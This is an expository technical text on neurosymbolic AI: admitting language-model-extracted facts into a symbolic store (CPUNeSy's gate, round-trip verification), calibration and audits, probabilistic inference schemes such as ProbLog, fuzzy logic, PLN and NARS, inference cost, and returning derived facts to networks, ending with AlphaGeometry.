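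A more explicit procedure, MenTaL, helped much more. The model keeps a table that links expressions to symbols, adding a row for each new concept and putting synonyms in the same row. If two expressions overlap, the model splits them into parts, so that "popular show" becomes "popular" and "show". Accuracy on the reworded FOLIO problems rose to 68.3% for GPT-4 and 61.3% for DeepSeek-V3. In a loop, the store would have to keep this table between texts, since a later text may say "pupil" where an earlier one said "student".

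Li, Cheng and colleagues measure drift as the average number of extra symbols per concept. This measure would miss wrong merges. If two different concepts share one symbol, neither has an extra one, so the drift score is zero. A builder who tunes a matching program to reduce drift should therefore also count wrong merges.

Translations of mathematical statements are similarly sensitive to wording. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), close paraphrases changed whether two models' translations into proof languages compiled and how well those translations matched a reference. The match score was BLEU, which compares sequences of words, so the compilation results are better evidence. A builder can run a similar test with little effort by rewording a few dozen inputs and comparing the entries that reach the store.

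### Types, scores and sources

A type check can be much stricter than parent(person, person) and still pass false entries. Li and colleagues tested CPUNeSy, their system for controlling what a language model may write into a store, on MedCalc-Bench Verified, where a system must read a clinical note and calculate a medical quantity. CPUNeSy checks the type and unit of every value before a program does the calculation, but a weight from an old visit would pass because it has the right type and unit. All 55 calculators gave the correct answer when they received the correct values, so any wrong answer must come from a value that the model misread. With DeepSeek as the network and two separate readings that had to agree, 35 of 733 answers were still wrong.

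An entry's score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the relations scored 0.9 are true. A builder can find out whether it is calibrated only by checking a sample of entries. The source should point to a particular sentence and record which model read it. Even then, the sentence may not support the relation. If the network reads the neighbour's letter, which describes Ann as Bob's aunt, and writes parent(Ann, Bob) with that letter as its source, the record looks complete even though the letter doesn't support it.

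Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test for such mistakes without a reference translation. A model turns a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a new formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A separate language model judged how far the English version had drifted from the original rule. Rules that failed the solver's check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed.

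The check has a large gap, though, because it can miss errors in the first translation. If the model turns "Ann is Bob's aunt" into parent(Ann, Bob), the English version becomes "Ann is Bob's parent", and the new formula is parent(Ann, Bob) again. The formulas agree because the second English sentence was generated from the first formula, without reference to the original sentence. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee a correct translation. Comparing the two English sentences could catch this error, but they used that comparison only to evaluate the method afterwards. A builder should also use it when deciding whether to admit a formula to the store.

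When the formulas disagree, a model looks for the translation step that failed and repairs only that step. This worked best when Claude diagnosed the failure. GPT-5.2's diagnoses were too unreliable for the targeted repair to keep its advantage.

### The gate in CPUNeSy

CPUNeSy separates two questions that many designs run together: whether a source supports a statement, and whether the statement follows from others. The language model proposes facts and Horn rules. For a proposal that is supposed to come from a source, the gate works as follows:

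1. It rejects the proposal if the types are wrong or if a source checker finds no support for it.
2. It records the evidence and adds the statement to the set of source statements.
3. It scans that set and leaves out of the working store anything that the other statements already imply.

The scan in step 3 saves space only if the source contains redundant statements. It found that 37.1% of the statements were redundant in a library of formal mathematics, but only 0.6% in a collection of contract law.

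The gate checks each step of a derived conclusion and requires a complete derivation from stored premises, with no circular steps and no chain longer than a set number of steps. CPUNeSy can then give the conclusion as an answer or cache it with a list of the premises it depends on. If someone withdraws a source statement, every cached conclusion that depends on it is also removed.

In a legal example from Li and colleagues, Chen and Zhou sign a subscription form in which they promise to conclude a full service contract a month later. Chen then refuses without good reason, and the question is whether Zhou is entitled to damages. The model extracts four facts from the story: there is a subscription form, it promises a future contract, its parties and subject are clear, and Chen refuses to conclude the contract. One rule derives from the first three facts that the form is a preliminary contract.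 A second rule combines this with the refusal to derive that Chen has breached a duty, and a third lets Zhou claim damages.

A model might skip this work and write "Zhou may claim damages" into the store as a fact. The engine would then find the answer among its premises and return it with a valid but trivial proof. CPUNeSy prevents this by letting the model write only relations that never appear as the conclusion of a rule. "May claim damages" is the conclusion of a rule, so the gate rejects it as a premise, and it can enter the closure only when the engine applies that rule.

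The same restriction would prevent the double counting in the family story. Since grandparent is the conclusion of a rule, the network could not write "Cid is Ann's grandson" back into the store as a new observation. But if a text states that Ann is Cid's grandmother and never names the parent between them, the store can't record that relationship. A builder could add a separate relation, reported-grandparent, and compare it with the derived grandparent relation, with no rule that turns a report into a fact.

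False premises of a permitted kind can still enter the store. If Chen had a good excuse and the model recorded a plain refusal, the vocabulary barrier would not block it. Only the source checker could catch the error, and the checker varies by task. In the legal questions, it does little more than check that the vocabulary is permitted and that the readings agree. For contracts, a language model rereads the document and checks each fact that contributed to the answer. Li and colleagues note that this model can share the misunderstandings of the one that extracted the fact.

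CPUNeSy also samples two separate readings of each question from the same model. The engine derives an answer from each reading, and the system abstains if the answers differ.

### What the gate adds to a solver

Li and colleagues separated the effect of the engine from the effect of the gate on 240 legal questions that each need two to four rule applications. In half of them, one link in the middle of the chain is missing, so the correct answer is no. The best neural baseline, a language model that was given the relevant rules and reasoned in text, got 87.9% right. The same model got 98.8% with a solver, one reading and no gate, and 97.1% with the restricted vocabulary and two readings.

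Almost all of the gain therefore came from the solver. The gated version answered 233 questions, all correctly, and abstained on the other seven, which count as errors in its 97.1% accuracy. The ungated solver gave two wrong answers and abstained once. The difference in accuracy is not statistically significant, and the gated version used twice as many tokens. Zero errors in 233 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.3%.

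In these runs, the vocabulary restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested the actual barrier afterwards by adding the desired conclusion to the facts for each of the 120 questions whose correct answer is no. The barrier rejected all 120, while the solver alone accepted them all. Both results follow from the design, so this test mainly confirms that the code works. Earlier runs with a broader vocabulary are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In those runs, 20 of 477 individual readings produced wrong answers, in some cases because the model had added the conclusion as a premise. In nine cases, both readings agreed on a wrong answer.

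Source rechecking had a clearer effect on ContractNLI, a benchmark that asks whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Li and colleagues kept both readings fixed and changed only whether the system rechecked the facts against the contract. With DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers passed the agreement rule. After rechecking, the system withheld 63 of them, along with 51 right answers. With Seed 2.0 Lite, another language model, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 right ones.

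Answers with a full certificate were still wrong 12.0% of the time for DeepSeek and 12.8% for Seed. The certificate covers only the derivation, so an answer can have one even if the model misread the contract.

The table gives the results on the public benchmarks, in percent. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as an error. The last column gives the results when the same language model answers the withheld questions without a certificate.

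| Benchmark and model | Best neural baseline | CPUNeSy, all questions | CPUNeSy, answered questions | Coverage | With fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI, Seed | 79.6 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| ContractNLI, DeepSeek | 79.9 | 70.9 | 88.7 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| MedCalc, Seed | 76.2 | 72.5 | 92.9 | 78.0 | 90.1 |
| MedCalc, DeepSeek | 85.5 | 63.5 | 95.2 | 66.6 | 90.4 |
| LeanDojo, Seed | 51.0 | 92.5 | 93.9 | 98.5 | 92.5 |
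| LeanDojo, DeepSeek | 51.5 | 79.0 | 88.3 | 89.5 | 83.5 |

Each LeanDojo task is to determine whether a mathematical result follows from others in a recorded graph of dependencies. The engine can compute this, while the language models scored close to chance. On 200 similar tasks from another proof library, CPUNeSy got 95.5% right, and the best baseline got 60.5% with a larger reasoning budget. On the separate task of choosing premises for a proof, CPUNeSy's restricted pool of candidates had the same recall as ordinary keyword search, 89.3%.

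On the medical questions, the fallback greatly raises accuracy but loses much of the protection against wrong answers. DeepSeek's fallback answered the 367 withheld questions, 296 correctly and 71 incorrectly, which raised the total number of wrong answers from 35 to 106. A system that uses a fallback should label those answers, and a loop should keep them out of the store.

### Why voting cannot remove shared errors

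The gate helped some language models and hurt others. On the 240 legal questions, two models from the K series beat their best neural baselines by 9.2 and 5.9 points when they used CPUNeSy. GLM-5.2 matched its baseline, while DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B each scored 7.9 points below theirs. These two models tended to make the same mistake in both readings, so the agreement rule accepted their errors. It also rejected some of their correct answers because the two readings disagreed.

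Voting works when errors are independent. If a model misreads a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, and each misreading is a separate accident, a majority of three readings is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But suppose the model always takes "subscription form" to mean a magazine order. A hundred readings will then agree on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues express this as a bound on the chance of giving a wrong answer after k readings:

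β(1 − e^(−2k(1/2 − s)²)) ≤ error ≤ β + e^(−2kd²)

Here β is the share of questions on which the readings have a common misunderstanding, and s, which is below 1/2, is the largest chance that a single reading avoids it. On all other questions, each reading is right with probability at least 1/2 + d. As k grows, both exponential terms shrink towards zero and the error approaches β, because more votes remove accidental errors but not shared misunderstandings.

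To measure β, someone has to compare a sample with the sources, because agreement between two readings doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. Using different models for the two readings may reduce shared errors, since Brunello, Curaba and colleagues cite evidence that model families make different translation errors. It would not prevent errors caused by a misleading prompt or a badly chosen vocabulary, which every model would share.

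### Auditing entries and pricing mistakes

An audit should start with a random sample of admitted entries, because only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate. A reviewer compares each entry with its source sentence and notes which step, if any, failed: vocabulary, reading, name, type or source. If 12 of 200 entries are wrong, the estimate is 6%, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 10.2%. The reviewer should also sample the entries that the gate held or rejected, since the recheck on contracts withheld almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

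Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, two people with training in logic at first disagreed about whether 9.1% of the FOLIO entries were correct. They also found that 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS sentences had more than one defensible reading. Ambiguous sentences like these are good candidates for holding, with each reading kept beside the source.

A builder can clean a store by letting a language model choose which entries people review first. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, a model judged each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement unless it judged the formula correct. Reviewers would then see malformed outputs first, followed by uncertain cases, those marked incorrect, and then those marked correct. With Gemma 4, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after review of 20% of the entries, compared with 76% in random order. For MALLS, reviewing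 5% was enough. These figures assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and part of the gain comes from the model's own corrections. Gemma marked about half of the entries correct, and more than 97% of those were right.

How strict the gate should be depends on how harmful mistakes are. Li and colleagues assign a weight to each wrong answer, abstention and token, add up the weighted totals, and divide by the number of questions. With DeepSeek on ContractNLI, rechecking removed 63 wrong answers and added 114 abstentions. Ignoring computation, it is worthwhile if a wrong answer has more than 114/63, or 1.81, times the weight of an abstention. For Seed, the threshold is 2.75. On the legal questions, the gated version avoided two wrong answers but added six abstentions and used about 145,000 more tokens, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer has more weight than three abstentions and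 about 73,000 tokens combined.

These thresholds apply to answers that someone reads once. A wrong premise in a store can support many later conclusions and return to the network on later turns, so it should carry a larger penalty. Holding back a candidate premise may do less harm than refusing an answer, because the source text remains available for a person or a better model to reread. Both reasons favour a stricter gate for the store than for answers to a user. The builder should set the penalties before looking at the results and then test the chosen gate on a fresh sample, a test that Li and colleagues recommend but have not yet done.

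## Reasoning over uncertain relations

Even a strict admission gate lets in relations that are only probably true, so the engine has to reason with scores. In the family story, it multiplied 0.9 by 0.8 and gave grandparent(Ann, Cid) a score of 0.72. Other engines instead compute an exact probability or use fuzzy logic, and OpenCog's Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) attach two numbers to each statement. These schemes can produce different scores from the same premises, and they require vastly different amounts of computation.

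### Exact probability over possible worlds

ProbLog, an extension of Prolog, treats a score as the probability that a fact is true. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a burglar alarm. A burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary and John each have a 0.7 chance of hearing the alarm, and each calls if they hear it.

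The four uncertain facts can be true or false in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or *possible worlds*. ProbLog assumes that the facts are independent, so a world's probability is the product of its four choices. The world in which all four facts are true has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0098. Within one world nothing is uncertain, and the engine applies its rules as usual. The probability of a conclusion q is then the total for the worlds in which it follows:

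P(q) = Σ P(w), over all worlds w in which the rules derive q

The alarm goes off with probability 0.28. Adding the burglary and earthquake probabilities, 0.1 and 0.2, would give 0.30, which is too high because it counts the worlds with both events twice. Mary calls with probability 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196, and so does John. Both call with probability 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.137. Multiplying 0.196 by itself would give 0.038, which is too low because it ignores that both calls depend on the same alarm.

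To avoid listing the worlds one by one, ProbLog works backward from the query to find the relevant rules, turns them into a single logical formula over the uncertain facts, and adds up the weights of all the true-or-false assignments that satisfy the formula. This last step is called *weighted model counting* because logicians call a satisfying assignment a model.

ProbLog also treats whatever it can't derive as false. If the network's output doesn't include who Cid's mother is, ProbLog gives any claim about Cid's maternal grandparents a probability of 0, although "unknown" would be a better answer. A program that passes ProbLog's results back to a language model should therefore distinguish a low probability from a missing premise.

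### Two derivations that share a premise

Suppose the question is whether Ann has any grandchild. The store holds parent(Ann, Bob) (a) with a score of 0.8, and parent(Bob, Cid) (b) and parent(Bob, Eve) (c) with scores of 0.5 each. Ann has a grandchild if a and b are both true, or if a and c are both true.

Each derivation has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An engine that treats the two as independent computes the probability that at least one succeeds as 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. This is too high because both derivations rely on the same premise, that Ann is Bob's mother (a). The exact calculation counts a once and requires at least one of b and c to be true, which gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60.

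The error looks small here, but it grows with the number of derivations. If the network lists ten possible children of Bob, each with a score of 0.5, the independent calculation gives 0.994 and the exact one gives 0.799. The first figure implies that Ann almost certainly has a grandchild through Bob, although the store assigns a probability of only 0.8 to Bob being her son. Every derivation depends on that premise, so adding more of them can't justify a score above 0.8.

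To avoid this mistake, an engine has to keep the provenance of each derivation and calculate the probability only at the end. If it reduces the first derivation to 0.4 and discards the premises, it can't later detect that the second derivation used the same fact.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic treats a score as a degree of truth, so "Bob lives near Ann" might be 0.7 true if he lives two streets away. It combines degrees with fixed operators, without using possible worlds. The table applies three common pairs of operators to the question about Ann's grandchild.

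| Scheme | x and y | x or y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | count worlds | count worlds | 0.60 |
| Minimum and maximum | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.50 |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 0.64 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 0.60 |

The Łukasiewicz operators match the exact answer by coincidence. If b and c were both 0.9, they would give 1, while the exact probability would be 0.79. The product operators always produce the error described above because they are the formulas for independent events.

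Minimum and maximum have an advantage when a store contains repeated evidence. The maximum of 0.5 and 0.5 is still 0.5, so counting a derivation twice doesn't change the score. But the minimum of a chain of premises at 0.95 is 0.95 however long the chain is, even though each added premise is another chance of error. These operators are therefore better for ranking conclusions than for estimating their probabilities. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) uses them to rank possible software bugs, where the order of the warnings matters more than the exact numbers.

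For most relations in a database of family relationships, it seems wrong to interpret a score as a degree of truth, as fuzzy logic does. Ann either is Bob's mother or isn't, and a score of 0.9 represents the network's uncertainty about whether she is.

### Strength and confidence

A single score can't show how much evidence is behind it. A relation that held in 9 of 10 cases and one that held in 900 of 1,000 would both get 0.9. Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), the logic of Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS, therefore uses two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence depends on the amount of evidence n and a constant k:

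c = n / (n + k)

With k = 1, one observation gives a confidence of 0.5, ten give 0.91, and a thousand give 0.999. PLN has a similar pair, strength and confidence. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) explains that strength is the estimated probability of a statement, and confidence reflects how certain that estimate is, for example through the width of an interval around it.

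A language model usually supplies only one number, so the builder has to decide what counts as an observation. Counting distinct sources is safer than counting extractions, because ten readings of the same letter would raise the confidence from 0.5 to 0.91 without adding any evidence.

PLN's deduction rule starts from two statements, that a share sAB of the As are Bs and that a share sBC of the Bs are Cs. It estimates the share of As that are Cs:

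sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC) / (1 − sB)

Here sB and sC are the shares of all items that are Bs and Cs. Suppose a store holds 1,000 people. A is the 100 people in Ann's photo album, B is her 200 relatives, and C is the 300 people who live in her village, so sB = 0.2 and sC = 0.3. If 80% of the people in the album are relatives and 90% of the relatives live in the village, then sAB = 0.8 and sBC = 0.9.

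1. Of the 80 relatives in the album, 90% should live in the village, which makes 72 people.
2. Since 180 of the 300 villagers are relatives, the other 120 are among the 800 people who are not. That is 15%.
3. Of the 20 people in the album who are not relatives, 15% should live in the village, which makes 3 people.
4. The total is 75 of 100, so sAC = 0.75.

Steps 1 and 3 each need an independence assumption. Being in the album must be independent of living in the village, both among Ann's relatives and among everyone else. But Ann might well photograph mostly the relatives who visit from far away. Without these assumptions, the figures in the example are compatible with any answer from 0.60 to 1.00, depending on who is in the album.

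*Probabilistic Logic Networks*, the book that sets out PLN, also derives the formula without assuming independence directly. The derivation averages over all the sets A, B and C that fit the given numbers, treating each possibility as equally likely. This justifies 0.75 as an average when nothing else is known, but the estimate may still be wrong for Ann's album. The book describes this inaccuracy as unavoidable when a dependency is unknown. If the store records how many people belong to all three groups, an engine can use that number instead of assuming independence.

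The inputs must also be consistent with each other. If A and B each cover 60% of all items, at least a third of the As must be Bs. A network that scores each statement separately can easily produce inconsistent inputs. The book's plotting code returns a strength of 0 for these. A program could then treat that 0 as a finding that no A is a C, so an engine should return an error instead.

The shares sB and sC also depend on the context. Goertzel points out that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life and much less probable in cosmic physics. NAL needs no such shares. In the version that Goertzel compares, its deduction rule is

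f = f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) and c = c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

For premises with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, NAL gives a conclusion with a frequency of 0.477 and a confidence of 0.634. When sB and sC are too uncertain to use, PLN multiplies the two strengths and the two confidences, which gives a strength of 0.42 and a confidence of 0.72. Multiplying the conclusion's frequency or strength by its confidence gives 0.3024 in both systems, because the bracketed term in NAL's confidence formula cancels the denominator of its frequency formula. But a program that accepts conclusions with a frequency or strength above 0.45 would accept NAL's and reject PLN's. In Goertzel's example of abduction, which reasons from two things that share a property, the products differ, at 0.084 for PLN and 0.118 for NAL.

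Goertzel reports a lower product, 0.232, for an alternative PLN formula, sAB·sBC / min(1, sAB + sBC), which assumes concepts have a simple geometric shape. That figure appears to be a mistake, because the two strengths add up to 1.3, so the minimum is 1 and the product is again 0.3024.

### Errors that come from the same source

ProbLog handles shared premises correctly, but its answer is exact only if the original facts are independent. If the errors in the family story's two parent relations are related, the probability that both relations are true can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80 instead of 0.72, and the range is wider for longer derivations.

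The independence assumption also limits what a network's scores can express. Suppose that "her grandson" refers to exactly one of Cid and Max, and the network gives each boy a separate score. If both scores are 0.5, the engine computes a 25% chance that both are meant and a 25% chance that neither is. The chance of exactly one reaches 100% only if the network gives one boy a score of 1 and the other 0. Training the network to satisfy the rule would push it towards certainty, even if the story doesn't indicate which boy is meant.

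van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that common training objectives bias such networks towards overconfidence. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that their conclusions depend on a non-standard objective that leaves out negative examples, and reports experiments in which the independence assumption helped learning. Later that year, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, proved that a model with independent concepts can never represent uncertainty over some combinations of them.

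The reply may be right about training with the standard objective, but the 2025 proof concerns what the scores can represent, so a different objective wouldn't remove that limit. A simple fix for Cid and Max is to have the network output one choice with two exclusive options, Cid at 0.5 and Max at 0.5. This works only if the builder knows in advance which relations exclude each other.

### Overconfident scores

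Exact inference does not correct inaccurate scores. If relations that the network scores at 0.95 are true only 80% of the time, the engine gives a conclusion from three of them a probability of 0.86 when it should be 0.51. With ten premises, the engine reports 0.60 when the correct figure is 0.11. The relative overstatement grows with each extra premise.

Many networks produce their scores with a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers can be inaccurate as probabilities even though they add up to 1. *Grounding Investor Views* (Florencio, 2026) proposes using such outputs directly to choose investments. One rule rates a company as promising if it is undervalued, has strong earnings and is financially healthy, and the engine multiplies the three scores. A view gets more weight in the portfolio when the resulting distribution is more concentrated,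 so an overconfident network would lead to larger bets. Multiplying the scores as probabilities also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful because all three come from the same company profile.

The random sample from an audit of the store can also show whether the scores are calibrated, if the reviewer groups the entries by score. Suppose it looks like this:

| Average score | Entries | True | Share true |
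|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the score and the share that is true, weighted by the number of entries. Here it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. More importantly, the highest scores are the least reliable, which the average does not show. A builder could replace 0.95 with 0.80 before the engine uses it, and then check the correction on a fresh sample. Doing this separately for each relation is worthwhile, since a network may be good at "mother" and poor at "cousin".

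The same sample can show whether errors in relations from one document are independent. If they are, and two relations each have a corrected score of 0.8, both should be true in about 64% of such pairs. A share of 75% would mean that errors tend to occur together, so multiplying the scores would understate the probability of a conclusion that depends on both relations.

Checking only the engine's final answers can miss errors in the network's predictions. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian still makes the car stop correctly. They call this a reasoning shortcut, and it becomes dangerous when another rule treats the two concepts differently. For example, an emergency vehicle may be allowed to pass a red light if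 no pedestrian is on the road. The reviewer therefore also has to check the scores for "pedestrian" and "red light".

### Why exact inference becomes expensive

The number of possible worlds doubles with every uncertain fact. Four facts give 16 worlds, 30 give about a billion, and 100 give more than 10³⁰. Weighted model counting avoids listing them, but *SMProbLog* (2021) notes that model counting is #P-complete in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method for all cases and most researchers doubt one exists.

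ProbLog's main remedy is to compile the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) places this compilation step between writing the formula and counting. For Ann's grandchild, the circuit is

a × (b + (1 − b) × c) = 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60

The two terms in the bracket cover mutually exclusive cases, so the engine can add them. The parts it multiplies share no facts. If a score changes, the engine reruns the same circuit with the new score. *XLOG* (2026) does most of this work on a graphics processor (GPU) and proves that each compiled circuit is equivalent to the original formula.

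Running a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the size of the formula. In a loop, the engine may also have to recompile the formula when the network adds a relation that bears on a query, because the new relation changes the formula. Compilation therefore suits a fixed set of rules and facts with changing scores better than a store that grows at every turn.

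Approximation can save much of the work. An engine can stop compiling early and return lower and upper bounds on a probability, as *Knowledge Compilation of Logic Programs Using Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2015) shows. For instance, after considering only a and b, it could bound the probability of a grandchild between 0.4 and 0.8. If the conclusion is useful only at 0.9 or above, further compilation is unnecessary. *DPNL* (2026) explores combinations of facts only as needed, so it can often avoid building every derivation.

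Other methods give up such guarantees. Lobster keeps only the most probable derivation of each conclusion, which would give 0.4 for Ann's grandchild instead of 0.60. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes A-NeSI, which trains a second network to estimate the result of the count. That network can have its own calibration errors.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) reasonably argues that neurosymbolic systems as a whole may still scale even though exact inference is intractable, and cites approximate training on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. Builders who need approximation should first compare its results with exact answers on small cases, since an error of 0.2 could matter more than the choice between PLN and ProbLog.

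### Choosing what to derive

ProbLog works backward from a query and can ignore unrelated facts. An engine that works forward from everything in the store has no such filter, and most of what it could derive is useless. According to Temple University's *Memory and Control*, NARS limits its reasoning with a probabilistic priority queue and shifts its attention as it works. OpenCog uses Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), which give each Atom a short-term importance value and treat importance as a currency that Atoms earn and pass on.

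In an early test, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues found that ECAN added little on two standard problems (*Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*). Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) suspected that the problems contained too little irrelevant information (*Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*). They took one, a small puzzle about which people in a group of friends smoke, and added random smokers, each with five random associates.

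In their loop, PLN was more likely to choose important Atoms as premises, and it took five inference steps per cycle. The program then measured how surprising each conclusion was. "Bob smokes" counted as surprising if Bob was much more likely to smoke than the average person in the store. Surprising conclusions gained importance, and some of that importance spread to related Atoms, which PLN then became more likely to use.

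Averaged over 100 runs, the number of cycles PLN needed to reach the correct conclusions with ECAN stayed in roughly the same range as noise increased. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach them once there was an appreciable amount of noise. This shows that attention can make an otherwise unguided forward search succeed on a toy problem, but it is weak evidence for larger problems, partly because Goertzel and colleagues changed ECAN during the experiments, for example by limiting its focus to 30 Atoms. They also compared ECAN only with unguided search. A backward search from the question "Does Bob smoke?" might have skipped most of the noise without any attention system.

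Surprise may also be a poor way to choose where to reason when a network supplies the premises. If the network misreads a letter and records that Bob is Ann's grandfather, the conclusions drawn from that error will be very surprising, and ECAN would direct more reasoning to them. That could be useful if it led the engine to recheck the letter, but the 2016 experiments did not test extraction errors.

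### How much time the symbolic part takes

Recent measurements show that reasoning can take longer than running the network. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, timed six systems on a GPU and found that the symbolic and probabilistic parts took between 34.8% and 63.9% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, Google's system for proving geometry theorems, these parts took 63.8% of the time but did 19.3% of the arithmetic. *CogSys* (2025) reports that in NVSA, a system for solving visual puzzles, the symbolic part took 87% of the time and did 19% of the arithmetic.

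GPUs run derivations inefficiently. They are suited to regular blocks of numbers, but derivations follow irregular links through memory, and each step often depends on the previous result. Wan and colleagues found that the GPU's arithmetic units were 98.4% busy during matrix multiplication and 29.3% busy during logic.

Wan and colleagues designed a special processor for this work and report that it is 12 to 50 times faster than ordinary GPUs. A whole system would speed up by less if only the reasoning gets faster. Removing all of AlphaGeometry's symbolic running time would make it 2.8 times as fast. For LINC, a logical reasoning system that spends 34.8% of its running time on symbolic work, the limit is 1.5 times. The symbolic share also depends on the network, and LINC's rose to 65.5% when Wan and colleagues gave it a smaller language model.

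Lobster is designed to make better use of existing GPUs. It translates rules into operations on long columns of data, so that thousands of GPU threads can do the same step at once. Across eight applications, it was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop, a similar engine that runs on ordinary processors. In training, which includes the network's own computation, the speedup ranged from 1.2 to 16 times. One task, tracing dashed lines in images, went from 41 hours to 32. Lobster was often about a hundred times as fast at predicting the structure of RNA molecules, but 40% slower on the shortest sequence.

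Biberstein and colleagues also tried ProbLog on two of the probabilistic tasks. It reached the two-hour limit in every run but one, and in that run it took 30 times as long as Lobster. The comparison with Scallop isolates the benefit of the GPU fairly well, because both engines run the same rules. The comparison with ProbLog also includes the effect of approximation, because ProbLog computed exact probabilities while Lobster used approximations that take less computation.

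## Returning derived facts to the network while it works

In a loop, the time an engine spends reasoning is useful only if its conclusions affect what the network does next. The engine can return facts or error messages to the network, a rule can call a network, or a program can assemble several networks into a new computation. None of these methods changes the network's weights.

Returning derived facts as text is the simplest method to build, but it is also the one a network can most easily ignore. A language model that is given "Ann is probably Cid's grandparent" can still answer that Ann is Cid's aunt. A network inside a rule or an assembled program can't bypass the engine this way, because the rule or program determines when the network runs and how its output is used.

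### Facts and error messages as text

A closure can contain thousands of statements, most of them irrelevant to the network's current task, so a program has to choose which ones to return and how much provenance to include. The line "Ann is probably Cid's grandparent" doesn't show that the conclusion depends on Bob. If later input identifies Bob as Ann's nephew, nothing connects this to the line about Cid. Adding "because Ann seems to be Bob's mother and Bob seems to be Cid's father" makes the line longer, but the network might then detect the conflict.

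Error messages need similar detail. Suppose the network proposes parent(Ann, Bob), parent(Bob, Cid) and parent(Cid, Ann). The engine derives that Ann is her own great-grandmother and rejects the set. A message that contains only "contradiction" doesn't identify the premises involved, while one that lists the three premises and their source sentences gives the network specific text to recheck. Even with that list, deleting any one of the three premises removes the contradiction, so the engine will accept the repair even if the network deleted a true premise.

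### Networks as parts of a program

When a rule calls a network, the engine can make fewer calls by checking the rule's other conditions first. For example, a rule might count two people as having met if they appear in photographs from the same day and place. Comparing every pair among 1,000 photographs would take 499,500 calls to an image network. If only 20 photographs share the right day and place, the engine needs 190 calls.

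*Neural module networks*, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, build a new program for each question. For "What colour is the dog's collar?", a parser might choose one small network that finds the dog, another that moves attention to the collar, and a third that names a colour. A question about the cat's bowl would reuse some of these parts in a different arrangement. At the time, the approach gave leading results on questions about photographs.

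OpenCog's version, *Cognitive Module Networks*, came from Alexey Potapov's group in 2019. It turned a question about an image into an AtomSpace query, which called neural networks to check conditions such as whether an object was red. Both systems' results on visual questions are now mainly of historical interest, because general multimodal models answer such questions without an assembled program. The designs are still useful examples of how to return derived facts so that the network can't ignore them. They can still fail if the parser chooses the wrong program or a module learns the wrong concept, like the network that reported a red light whenever it detected a pedestrian.

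### Proposing points in olympiad geometry

Geometry is a good test of run-time loops because researchers have measured many of the parts separately. Proofs in school geometry often need a point that the problem doesn't mention. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, built AlphaGeometry so that a language model proposes such points and an engine does all the deduction. Take a triangle ABC with AB = AC, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

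1. The engine computes the closure of the premises and doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine adds BD = DC and computes the closure again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal.

If step 3 had failed, the model would have proposed another point, given the problem and D.

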